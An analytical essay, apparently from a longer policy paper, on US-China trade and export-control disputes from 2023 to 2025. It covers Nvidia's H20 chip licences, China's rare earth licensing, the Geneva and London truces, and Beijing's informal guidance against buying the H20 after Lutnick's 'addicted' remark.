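Gallium and germanium are used in specialised chips, fibre optics and night-vision equipment, and China produces nearly all the world's gallium. MOFCOM announced the licensing requirement three days after the Dutch government published its equipment controls and three days before Yellen arrived in Beijing. Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told the state newspaper China Daily that this was just a start. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August 2023, the first month under licensing, but shipments then resumed in smaller amounts.

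In December 2024, China replied within a day. Four Chinese industry associations also advised their members against relying on American chips, which they called no longer safe, and a week later China's competition authority opened an investigation into Nvidia. Beijing had become better equipped to respond, so the shortening gap between American actions and Chinese replies may not reflect falling trust alone. New Chinese regulations on dual-use exports took effect on 1 December, the day before the American rule. Officials may also have had their reply ready because they had expected the rule for months, as the companies stockpiling memory chips had.

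### Better explanations, little trust

The Biden years are a useful comparison with the Trump years because the style of policy changed so much. Officials explained their reasons in long speeches. The administration issued its main chip rules in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and Commerce Secretary Raimondo said in 2023 to expect updates at least once a year. Biden did not promise a sanctioned company relief by tweet, as Trump had done for ZTE in 2018. If unpredictable announcements were the main obstacle to trust, trust should have improved somewhat in these years.

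Chinese behaviour shows little sign of one. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's largest internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly A800s for delivery the following year. They were buying ahead of a restriction they expected, which came in October. Beijing put another 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into its national chip fund in May 2024. The fund dates from 2014, so the new money is weaker evidence than the orders.

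Companies and governments in these years could forecast fairly well that American policy would become more restrictive. But a rival that tightens its controls every autumn does not earn trust by being predictable.

The inequality from the previous section helps to explain why. The Biden administration refused on principle to bargain over its controls, so China faced them whatever it did. With the restriction almost certain (*t* close to 1) and relief very unlikely (*a* close to 0), no concession was worth making. China sensibly reduced its dependence on American supply and found something of its own to withhold. This followed from treating the controls as security policy, and officials who believed in them would have thought the result acceptable.

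An American explanation of the mistrust therefore starts with US aims. The US wanted to keep the largest lead it could in a technology that China considers essential to its future, and China would not have welcomed that however the US worded it. In *Jake Sullivan*, an interview with Schneider after he left office, Sullivan said he had believed from the beginning that competition between the two countries was a defining feature of modern geopolitics. By the end, even some people inside the administration doubted the aim. In December 2024 Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was a fool's errand, and that spending on American industry mattered more than export controls.

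Chinese officials blamed US conduct, especially the widening of controls that Washington had described as a "small yard." Xi told Biden near San Francisco in November 2023 that suppressing China's technology deprived its people of their right to development. In March 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked what credibility a major country could have if it always said one thing and did another. In a call that April, Xi complained that Washington kept adding Chinese companies to its lists, and said this created risks instead of reducing them. Yuan, the economist who said of ZTE that cooperation can suddenly flip, wanted China to stay open, and each expansion of the controls made that position harder to defend at home.

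The record supports part of the Chinese complaint. Washington began with two companies' chips in August 2022, and by January 2025 it was rationing AI chips across most of the world. American officials could answer that much of this was closing loopholes. The H800 was far more powerful than the A100, and leaving it on sale would have made the original rule pointless. That defence works well for the October 2023 change to the chip thresholds, less well for the new categories of equipment, and worse for the worldwide quotas, which affected countries that had nothing to do with the original dispute. Sullivan's standard also makes it hard to separate closing loopholes from expanding the controls, since any way China narrows the gap counts as a loophole.

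The comparison has other weaknesses. Biden inherited the mistrust left by ZTE, Huawei and the tariff war. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 and the Chinese balloon that the US shot down in February 2023 would have damaged relations under any chip policy. The two governments also cooperated on other issues. They restored military contacts after the November 2023 meeting, and a year later they agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Regular contact may have helped on these issues, where neither side was asking the other to give up an advantage.

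Washington also never kept its chip rules unchanged long enough to show whether China would come to rely on them. The closest case is Nvidia's H20 chip. The thresholds that permitted it lasted from October 2023 to the end of Biden's term, and Chinese companies bought it in very large numbers. In July 2024 the Financial Times cited an estimate that Nvidia would deliver more than a million that year, worth about $12 billion. Beijing allowed purchases on that scale, but the companies had few comparable chips to choose from and good reason to buy quickly.

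## The H20 licence requirement and the Geneva truce, April to June 2025

### A chip within the published limits

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence, because it had designed the chip to stay under the October 2023 export limits. Nellis of Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had increased their H20 orders as DeepSeek's cheap AI models became popular.

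On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Nvidia (2025) disclosed both messages in a securities filing. The government said the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's speed in reading its memory, exchanging data with other chips, or some combination of the two. The limits published in 2023 applied to computing performance and density and did not cover either speed.

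The security argument was reasonable, because BIS had restricted supplies to large Chinese supercomputers since 2022. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the machine DeepSeek used to train its V3 model probably broke those restrictions (Reuters, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, carried by Fidelity). But Nvidia could not have worked out from the published thresholds that the H20 would need a licence.

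Other signs had pointed the opposite way. Data Center Dynamics noted that, days before the filing, press reports suggested the administration had decided not to restrict the H20 after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. On 14 April, the day of the second message, Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States. Reuters reported that Nvidia had not warned some of its large Chinese customers about the licence requirement and that they were still expecting deliveries.

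No official had publicly promised that the H20 would stay legal, so Washington broke no formal assurance. Raimondo had threatened in 2023 to control redesigned chips, and that threat came true sixteen months later under a different president.

Nvidia first expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. On 28 May Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for China and had no comparable market for it elsewhere.

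The first message came on the day Trump raised his new tariff on Chinese goods to 125 percent, but nothing in the filing connects the H20 requirement to the trade war. Officials had been considering a restriction since January.

### China's rare earth licences

Trump had announced the first version of that tariff, 34 percent, on 2 April. On 4 April China matched it and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covered the metals, their alloys and compounds, and magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium. Car makers use such magnets in motors because terbium and dysprosium help the magnets work at high temperatures.

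China's Ministry of Commerce and its customs service issued *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, which took effect the same day. It applied to exports to every country. Its stated grounds were national security and non-proliferation, and it did not mention tariffs or the United States. This wording became important five weeks later.

Because the requirement applied worldwide, it also hurt companies outside the dispute. By early June, European suppliers had closed several plants and production lines, according to *Urgent action needed* (2025) by CLEPA, their trade association. CLEPA estimated that Chinese authorities had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications made since early April. Procedures differed between provinces, and some officials asked for commercially sensitive designs and data.

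American firms also struggled to get magnets. In late June, *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely* (Amann, Piovaccari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chinese magnet exports had fallen by roughly 75 percent. Ford had shut factories for lack of magnets. Dexter Magnetic Technologies, an American magnet maker with some defence customers, had received 5 of the 180 licences it wanted. Its chief executive said a supplier's paperwork took about 45 days to complete, followed by a wait of 45 days or more.

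### What the Geneva text covered

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and published their agreement the next day. By then American tariffs on many Chinese goods had reached 145 percent, combining the 125 percent tariff with an earlier 20 percent one, and China was charging 125 percent in return. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each side cancelled the increases made after the first 34 percent, suspended 24 of those 34 percentage points for 90 days and kept the other 10. The American total fell to 30 percent and the Chinese retaliatory rate to 10 percent.

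China also promised to take "all necessary administrative measures" to suspend or remove its "non-tariff countermeasures taken against the United States since April 2". The statement did not list those countermeasures or mention rare earths, chips, export controls or visas. The United States promised nothing beyond the tariff cuts. The two governments agreed to keep talking, with Vice Premier He Lifeng representing China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer representing the United States. The governments created no procedure for deciding whether either side had broken the deal.

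American officials were sure the promise covered rare earths. When a Fox News interviewer asked Greer whether China had agreed to lift those restrictions, he answered, "Yep, the Chinese have agreed to remove those countermeasures," according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), said China had agreed to "eliminate retaliation".

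Beijing began lifting some measures, and within days it suspended a ban on dual-use exports to 28 named American companies. An Associated Press story in the Dayton Daily News, *China blasts new US rule banning use of Huawei's Ascend advanced computer chips*, described the change as the end of a ban on rare earth exports to the United States, but the worldwide licence requirement of 4 April stayed in force. On 29 May a reporter asked when China might cancel or suspend that requirement. The spokesperson replied, without mentioning Geneva, that controls on dual-use goods were common international practice, according to the ministry's transcript, *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (May 29, 2025)*.

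The joint statement's wording allows either interpretation. China imposed the requirement two days after 2 April, alongside its retaliatory tariffs, so it looks like a countermeasure. But a control on exports to all countries is not obviously a measure "taken against the United States". *London Calling*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the agreement's rapid decline to the two sides' different understandings of what China had pledged.

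### What each side called a breach

Beijing complained first, about guidance that BIS introduced on 13 May, the day after the truce. The guidance covered Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. In the first version, BIS stated that using them "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. In the same press release, BIS announced that it was abandoning the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with it.

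BIS relied on an existing rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, use or service an item knowing that someone broke the export regulations in connection with it. In *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS argued that Chinese firms had probably designed the Ascend chips with American software, or had them made on equipment that depended on American technology, without the necessary licence. It therefore presumed that the prohibition applied to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Users risked fines, loss of export privileges and imprisonment, although companies could obtain a chip solely to test it. As written, the guidance could apply to a Chinese company using a Chinese chip inside China.

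BIS revised the press release within days. The later version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using the chips. According to Fortune (2025), Bloomberg noticed that the phrase "anywhere in the world" had been removed. The guidance kept its presumption and penalties, so the revision changed the tone more than a user's legal position. Some Chinese observers nonetheless thought Washington was backing off, according to Geopolitechs' *Why the U.S. Accused China of Breaking the Geneva Deal*.

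On 19 May MOFCOM acknowledged the new wording but said the substance was the same, and it accused Washington of seriously violating the Geneva consensus, as CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025) reported. Two days later it warned that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might break Chinese law, including the law against foreign sanctions, according to Asia News Network's *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (2025). A multinational company that used Ascend chips in China now risked punishment in the United States if it kept them and in China if it removed them on American instructions.

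Washington then stopped a wide range of exports. On 23 May, according to the German firm Siemens, the government told makers of chip-design software about new controls on sales to China. Engineers need this software, known as electronic design automation, to lay out the billions of components on a modern chip, and Siemens, Cadence and Synopsys dominate the market. Synopsys (2025) received a letter about the controls on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts. It also stopped sales and new orders in China, according to an internal letter obtained by Reuters (*Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions*, Free Malaysia Today).

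In its letter to Cadence, BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis called the method new in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). BIS had normally used such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers, but these covered every customer in China. Chinese engineers could keep using software already on their machines but could not get updates or repairs.

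As well as restricting the software, BIS revoked some existing licences and required new ones for chemicals, machine tools, aviation equipment, butane and ethane, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025). One source told Reuters that the measures appeared to target "choke points". Business Recorder reported that GE Aerospace lost permission to supply engines to COMAC, China's state-owned aircraft maker. China had bought nearly half of American exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, in 2024, according to The Standard's *US ethane exports to China hit new roadblock with licence requirement*.

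On 28 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke visas for Chinese students", including those with links to the Communist Party or in critical fields. The National Law Review's *State Department Issues ‘Put America First, Not China’ Visa Statement* (2025) reproduces his full statement.

Washington's own complaint was about the mineral licences. On 30 May Trump wrote that China "HAS TOTALLY VIOLATED ITS AGREEMENT WITH US", without explaining how, but Greer told CNBC that the Chinese were "slow-rolling their compliance" and that minerals were not flowing as agreed. According to the Reuters report of these remarks, *Trump says China has 'totally violated' Geneva deal with US on tariffs*, an American official said that US export controls had never been part of the Geneva deal.

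MOFCOM answered on 2 June that China had carried out the agreement in full, and it named three American breaches: the AI chip guidance, the halt to software sales and the student visa measures. It also said that the United States "unjustly shifts blame", according to Global Times' *US seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025). The next day Reuters asked the Foreign Ministry whether China would speed up its rare earth licences for car makers. Spokesperson Lin Jian had just denounced the American measures at some length, but he referred this question to "competent authorities" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on June 3, 2025*).

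### London and what the two sides traded

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators met in London on 9 and 10 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, joined Bessent and Greer. He had not been given a role in the talks at Geneva, so his presence suggested that export controls were now open to discussion. The two sides announced a framework for carrying out what they had already agreed in Geneva and on the call. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, noted that the two sides had wasted 30 of their 90 days on these disputes, according to Fortune (2025).

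Neither government published the framework, and most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from anonymous sources. China promised faster approval for American manufacturers outside the defence industry and offered a "green channel" for trusted firms, according to a Reuters source cited by Capital Brief. The licences would last six months. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by investingLive (2025), reported that China had chosen this short period to preserve its leverage, and that Washington had agreed in return to ease controls on jet engines, their parts and ethane.

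The two sides signed a fuller version in late June. Bessent then said shipments would speed up for every American company that had regularly bought the magnets. Beijing said only that it would process applications in accordance with the law, and neither side announced any change to the licensing system. On 2 July, Synopsys received a second letter from BIS, which withdrew the 29 May restrictions with immediate effect (Synopsys, 2025).

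| Measure | Who called it a breach | Position in early July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 licence requirement, 9 April | Neither side, since it came before the truce | In force, though Washington cleared the way for new sales later that month |
| Chinese rare earth licences, 4 April | United States | In force, with faster approvals for civilian users |
| Ascend guidance, 13 May | China | In force, with a milder press release |
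| Chip-design software, 23 to 29 May | China | Withdrawn |
| Jet engines and ethane, late May | Absent from MOFCOM's list of 2 June | Eased |
| Student visas, 28 May | China | Trump said Chinese students were welcome |

Nearly all the measures the United States changed were less than six weeks old. The older chip controls stayed in place, and Bessent denied any "quid pro quo" of AI chips for rare earths, according to Arab News' *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved, sources say*. China likewise kept its rare earth licence requirement and gave no commitment on magnets for American weapons. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) found the controls largely unchanged almost a year later.

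### Vague terms or tests of leverage

One explanation for these weeks is that the Geneva text was so vague that each government did what it believed the text allowed and thought the other was cheating. The events of mid-May fit this explanation well. BIS had to announce something about the diffusion rule before companies had to comply with it on 15 May, and that deadline may be why the Ascend guidance came out the day after the truce. American officials also seem to have treated technology controls as separate from trade. According to Geopolitechs, some of them worried that new controls would derail the negotiations, which suggests poor coordination more than a plan.

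Slow Chinese licensing also has an innocent explanation. MOFCOM had created a worldwide requirement overnight and received many applications. China recorded no gallium or germanium exports in the first month of licensing in 2023, when no truce was in force. European companies also waited, although Beijing had no evident reason to punish them for Trump's tariffs. Dexter's chief executive described a timetable under which an application begun in early April would produce a licence in early July at best.

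The other explanation is that each government was testing how much pressure the other could bear. For the American measures of late May, this is the better account. AIAA's *U.S. Suspends Exports of Jet Engine and Semiconductor Technology to China* (2025) relays a New York Times report, based on two informed sources, that the suspensions were a response to China's mineral restrictions. Buchwald and Liu's *Trump administration orders some US companies to halt sales to China* reports that the Commerce Department said only that it was reviewing exports of strategic significance, and Reuters could not establish whether the later suspensions were related to the trade dispute. But it is hard to see what military danger justified a sudden control on a raw material for plastics. BIS also withdrew the software restriction after five weeks, though nothing public suggests that the risk of military use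 had fallen. Kirkland & Ellis had written beforehand that BIS might retract the letters if relations improved.

The evidence on China's motives is more mixed. By late June the approval rate for European suppliers had risen from 25 to 60 percent, but Amann and colleagues quote a European official who thought China was approving the "bare minimum" needed to keep factories open. Applications with American end users took longer. The six-month licences also suggest that China was limiting approvals deliberately, since a ministry that was short of staff would be unlikely to want to process every application twice a year. Still, some of the increase in June would have happened without the London talks, as the first applications reached the end of the queue.

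The two explanations are compatible, because a vague promise is useful to a government that wants to keep its leverage. MOFCOM could hold back magnets, Washington could restrict software, and both could truthfully say that the joint statement never mentioned these goods. A clearer text would have removed this defence, but the two sides might then have failed to agree on any text. If Greer had insisted on naming rare earths, He Lifeng could have asked him to name export controls in return, and the Americans had come to Geneva to talk about tariffs.

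The London talks succeeded where the Geneva talks had failed, at least for a few weeks, even though neither government published a text. The difference was that each side now held something the other urgently needed. The restrictions were so painful (a large *R* in the earlier inequality) that both governments would concede something even on a doubtful assurance. They also did not have to rely on each other for long, because the licences lasted six months and BIS could reissue its export letters in a day.

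Beijing had more reason than Washington to be pleased with the exchange. The Biden administration had refused to bargain over export controls, but two months of magnet shortages led the Trump administration to lift one that it had justified on military grounds. Until mid-July, Washington could reply that it had given up only controls it had just imposed and had kept those on advanced chips.

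## The H20 returns to sale and Beijing discourages buyers, July to September 2025

On 14 July 2025, three months after Washington halted H20 sales by requiring a licence, Nvidia announced that it was applying for licences and that the US government had promised to grant them. Nvidia also introduced an RTX Pro chip for China, which it recommended for simulating factories and warehouses.

The licence requirement stayed in force, so a Chinese company that ordered H20s was relying on a promise made to an American firm. BIS could withdraw that promise without changing any rule.

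Officials also changed their account of the risk, although the H20 itself was the same chip. In April the government had warned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 23 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Bloomberg TV that the administration had at first seen "a pretty powerful chip", but that the H20 had since fallen to fourth-best and was comparable to Huawei's best (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

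Lutnick presented the reversal as a trade for rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Bessent had earlier denied any such exchange. "As the Chinese deliver their magnets, then the H20s will come off," Lutnick said in July, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Beijing indicated publicly that the H20 was not part of any deal, and Bloomberg suggested that China might never have asked for the chip. By contrast, Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained in a letter to Lutnick that the administration had "gifted Beijing one of its top demands" on the day China tightened its own controls on battery technology (Shaheen, 2025).

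A government gets something in return for a concession only if the other side wants the concession and admits to receiving it. If Beijing had accepted Lutnick's account, it would have owed Washington a steady supply of magnets in return for a chip that Washington could block again. Beijing therefore had some reason to play down the H20 even before Lutnick caused offense.

### Why "addicted" was a bad word to choose

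Lutnick told CNBC on 15 July, the day after Nvidia's announcement, that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, but "the fourth one down, we want to keep China using it", as Quartz quoted him. He thought China was quite capable of making its own chips, so he argued that the US should stay one step ahead and sell Chinese companies enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack".

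A technology stack is a set of hardware and the software that runs on it. Developers who use Nvidia's chips usually write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and would have to rewrite and retest much of their work to move to Huawei's chips. According to *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* in Tom's Hardware, CUDA is the main reason Chinese companies hesitate to leave Nvidia. Lutnick was describing a familiar commercial strategy, and an American executive might call a product addictive as a compliment.

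In China the word recalls the Opium Wars. British merchants sold Indian opium in China for decades in defiance of Chinese bans, partly to pay for tea. In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu destroyed more than 1,000 tonnes of the opium, and Britain went to war. China lost, ceding Hong Kong Island and opening five ports to British trade in 1842. After losing a second war, to Britain and France, it legalised the opium trade and gave up Kowloon. Chinese schools teach the first war as the start of a "century of humiliation" that ended with the Communist victory in 1949. Lutnick had described a foreign seller supplying just enough of a product to keep Chinese customers needing more, so the comparison was easy to make.

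Commentators, including Tom's Hardware, linked "addicted" to opium, but it is less clear that senior officials did. The Financial Times' sources said that leaders found the remarks "insulting", which could apply equally to "fourth best" and "addicted".

Beijing could also have learned most of what Lutnick revealed about American aims from other sources. Bloomberg reported that other officials were saying, in milder language, that China's AI industry should stay reliant on less advanced American technology to deny Huawei revenue and experience. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which studies competition with China, proposed selling only chips slightly better than China could make in quantity. The committee also wanted to hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's, and argued that this would "extend Chinese dependence" on American hardware.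 A Chinese planner who followed the debate would have noticed that American supporters and critics of the sales both wanted China to stay dependent.

### Private instructions and public suspicion

About a week after the interview, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began giving large technology companies informal "window guidance" on the H20. It told firms such as ByteDance and Alibaba to place no new orders until it had finished a national security review, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, which summarised the Financial Times. The industry ministry privately repeated the message. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, asked companies to avoid all Nvidia chips, according to Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*.

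Bloomberg reported milder guidance on 12 August. Its sources said officials had sent letters to a range of firms over several weeks discouraging use of the H20, especially in government and security-related work, but the letters did not amount to a ban. In some letters, officials asked companies why they bought H20s instead of Chinese chips, whether they needed to, and whether they had found security problems. The two newsrooms may have heard about different letters from different agencies, or Beijing may have tightened its position during August. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right because the government published none of the guidance.

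On 31 July, China's internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track or control a chip remotely. In a notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control, according to Fortune (2025).

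The next day People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, posted a commentary on its social media account titled "Nvidia, How Can We Trust You?" The newspaper said Nvidia had to provide "convincing security proof" to regain the market's trust, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese State Media Also Pressures Nvidia to Submit Security Evidence*. Nvidia could hardly meet this demand in full, because a company can open its designs to inspectors but cannot prove to a suspicious customer that nobody has hidden anything.

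Zhang and Goh reported in *China Knocks Nvidia H20 GPUs As Unsafe, Not Advanced* that on 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, added that the H20 was neither safe nor technologically advanced. The account may have been echoing Lutnick, who had told television audiences much the same about the chip's quality in July.

Other parts of the government were friendlier. The commerce and foreign ministries had welcomed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Beijing in July as a goodwill gesture during the trade talks, according to Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025), another summary of Financial Times reporting. After that visit, Chinese customers showed enough interest that Nvidia asked TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, to reopen its H20 production lines.

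### Fifteen percent

The first H20 licences came in early August, after Huang met Trump and agreed to give the government 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD accepted the same terms for its China chip, the MI308. *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) called the offer unprecedented.

The legal basis for taking a share of Nvidia's revenue was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge for handling licence applications. On 27 August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The company warned in a filing that any request for a share of its revenue might lead to lawsuits.

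The arrangement was hard to reconcile with the American security argument, because a payment to the US Treasury does nothing to keep a chip out of a Chinese military laboratory. Officials could answer that they had judged the H20 weak enough to sell and were merely collecting some money as well, but they had judged otherwise in April. Bloomberg described the deal as a sign of a transactional approach to policies that Washington had long treated as non-negotiable. For a Chinese official who remembered ZTE, it was further evidence that Washington would bargain over export controls.

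The payment was too informal to make American supply more reliable. A government that earns money from each sale has some reason to let sales continue, but no rule promised continued licences in return or fixed the rate, and when Trump offered China the stronger H200 in December, he wanted a 25 percent share.

By 27 August Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licences. It left the chip out of its sales forecast, though Kress said it could sell between $2 billion and $5 billion worth that quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. The Chinese guidance probably caused a large part of the shortfall, but not necessarily all of it, because only some customers had licences, those licences were a few weeks old at most, and the payment terms were unsettled.

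### What the Financial Times reported

The claim that Lutnick's remarks led to the Chinese guidance comes from a Financial Times article of 21 August, which reported that the remarks had prompted a group of regulators to restrict H20 sales. Two people with knowledge of the regulators' recent decisions told the newspaper that some senior leaders had found the comments insulting and that policymakers then looked for ways to stop companies buying the chip, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements* also noted. People familiar with the companies' plans said several had paused or cut their orders.

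This is decent evidence that the remarks caused offence and that people close to the decision thought the offence mattered. It is weaker evidence that nothing would have happened without them. A person close to the policymakers told the newspaper that the speech gave the regulators "one more reason to intensify" efforts they were already making. The article's opening makes a stronger claim, and many retellings missed the difference. TipRanks' *U.S. Official's 'Insulting' Remarks Reportedly Irked China Against Nvidia's (NVDA) AI Chips*, for example, described the remarks as "sparking" China's efforts.

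The sources may have had their own motives for blaming an American official, since doing so made the restriction look like Washington's fault and might have encouraged the White House to keep Lutnick off television. They may also have sincerely mistaken the argument people used in meetings for the reason behind the decision.

Bloomberg's article, published nine days earlier, is a partial check on the Financial Times account. It relied on more than half a dozen people familiar with Beijing's policy discussions, and attributed the guidance to fear that the chips could be tracked or switched off and to the wish to move buyers to Chinese suppliers. It did not mention the "addicted" remark. The omission does not refute the Financial Times, since Bloomberg's sources may not have known what senior leaders felt, but it suggests that officials could explain the guidance without Lutnick.

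### Provocation and the Chinese public

Besides offending leaders, a foreign insult could affect policy by angering the public so much that leaders have to respond. Researchers have tested parts of this idea in China with survey experiments like the one Cebul and colleagues ran on Americans.

Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments on territorial and maritime disputes, one describing an invented crisis and the other reminding people of selected recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had first explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague and empty threats. They also rated the government higher when it presented restraint as a step towards later success, and reminders of past foreign injustice increased approval of diplomacy. Li and Chen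 (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults and found substantial disapproval of empty threats and commitments, because respondents worried about China's international reputation.

Those experiments test how people react to their own government's words, while *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) looks at foreign actions. It combines two survey experiments with a study of real US naval patrols in the South China Sea, which the researchers could not assign at random. When people saw an incident as a provocation, they became more likely to disapprove of a government that failed to respond. Leaders could bring this pressure on themselves by denouncing a provocation, including one that was exaggerated or long past. Memories of foreign injustice therefore made patience easier in the 2019 experiments and harder in the 2022 ones, perhaps because the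 government used them to justify restraint in the first case and to stir up anger in the second.

In separate experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence that coercion can provoke people, and more tentative evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation are the reasons.

Beijing does not seem to have been under much public pressure in the H20 episode. If officials had feared popular anger over the interview, or wanted to use it, they would probably have denounced Lutnick loudly. Instead, they gave companies private instructions and complained in public about back doors. The Chinese online debate that ThePrint described was also about whether American export laws might allow hidden controls in chips.

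Private guidance also leaves leaders free to change their minds. One person told the Financial Times that because the H20 guidance was informal, there was "some room for future changes". Quek and Johnston, in *Can China Back Down?*, cite evidence that Chinese leaders may prefer such flexibility in a crisis. Their own 2015 experiment, about an imagined conflict with Japan, suggests that leaders can calm the public by, for example, accepting United Nations mediation or threatening economic sanctions instead of force. Beijing had less need to calm the public in the H20 case.

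The newspaper's claim was about senior leaders' own feelings, which no survey of the public can measure. Weiss's comparison of five surveys found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that elites and internet users were more hawkish than ordinary citizens. This is weak evidence that leaders may be no calmer than the public. But the elites who answer surveys are not the few people who decide chip policy, and those few know far more than any respondent about how many chips Huawei can make. Disputes over islands and warships may also arouse stronger feelings than an export licence. The experiments make it plausible that an insult would strengthen hardliners in Beijing, but they don't measure how much it did so in July 2025.

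### How much the remark can explain

The guidance came about a week after the interview, which seems to support the Financial Times' account, but it also came about eight days after the reversal on H20 sales.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Bloomberg reports Chinese guidance against buying the H20 |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 |
| May 2025 | US lawmakers propose tracking features for exported chips |
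| 14 July | Nvidia announces that Washington will grant licences |
| 15 July | Lutnick's CNBC interview |
| About 22 July | The internet regulator tells large companies to pause orders |
| 23 July | The US AI Action Plan endorses location checks |
| 31 July | The internet regulator summons Nvidia |
| Mid-September | Regulators tell companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D |

Nvidia had no licence to ship the H20 to China between April and mid-July, so Chinese regulators had little reason to discourage orders. Any new guidance was therefore likely to come soon after the US reversed its policy, regardless of what Lutnick said on television.

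Regulators had also given such guidance before. Ten months before the interview, *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024) described the report that they were steering AI companies away from the H20. They had introduced energy-efficiency standards that the chip failed to meet, and Tom's Hardware mentions a requirement that Chinese data centres buy at least half their AI chips from domestic makers. Yet companies kept buying the H20 until the April licence requirement, and large companies started to comply with the guidance only in July and August.

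The companies themselves were part of the reason. When Washington cut off the H20 in April, they tested chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, more widely than before. Some became more willing to use them for inference, according to the Financial Times. If an American action changed these buyers' minds, it was more likely the April licence requirement than the July interview.

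Beijing's support for domestic chipmakers explains well why it discouraged H20 purchases. Cambricon's shares rose by their daily limit of 20 percent on the news of the guidance. But the timing is harder to explain this way, because China was still short of chips. DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei processors, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. Biden administration officials had estimated that losing the H20 would make it three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies to run advanced models. That expense may be why Beijing began with informal pressure rather than a full ban. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Bloomberg that Beijing seemed to be using uncertainty to reserve enough customers for Huawei's output while letting companies buy H20s for the rest of their needs. Beijing also sent companies letters requesting justification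 for their purchases, which is consistent with his interpretation.

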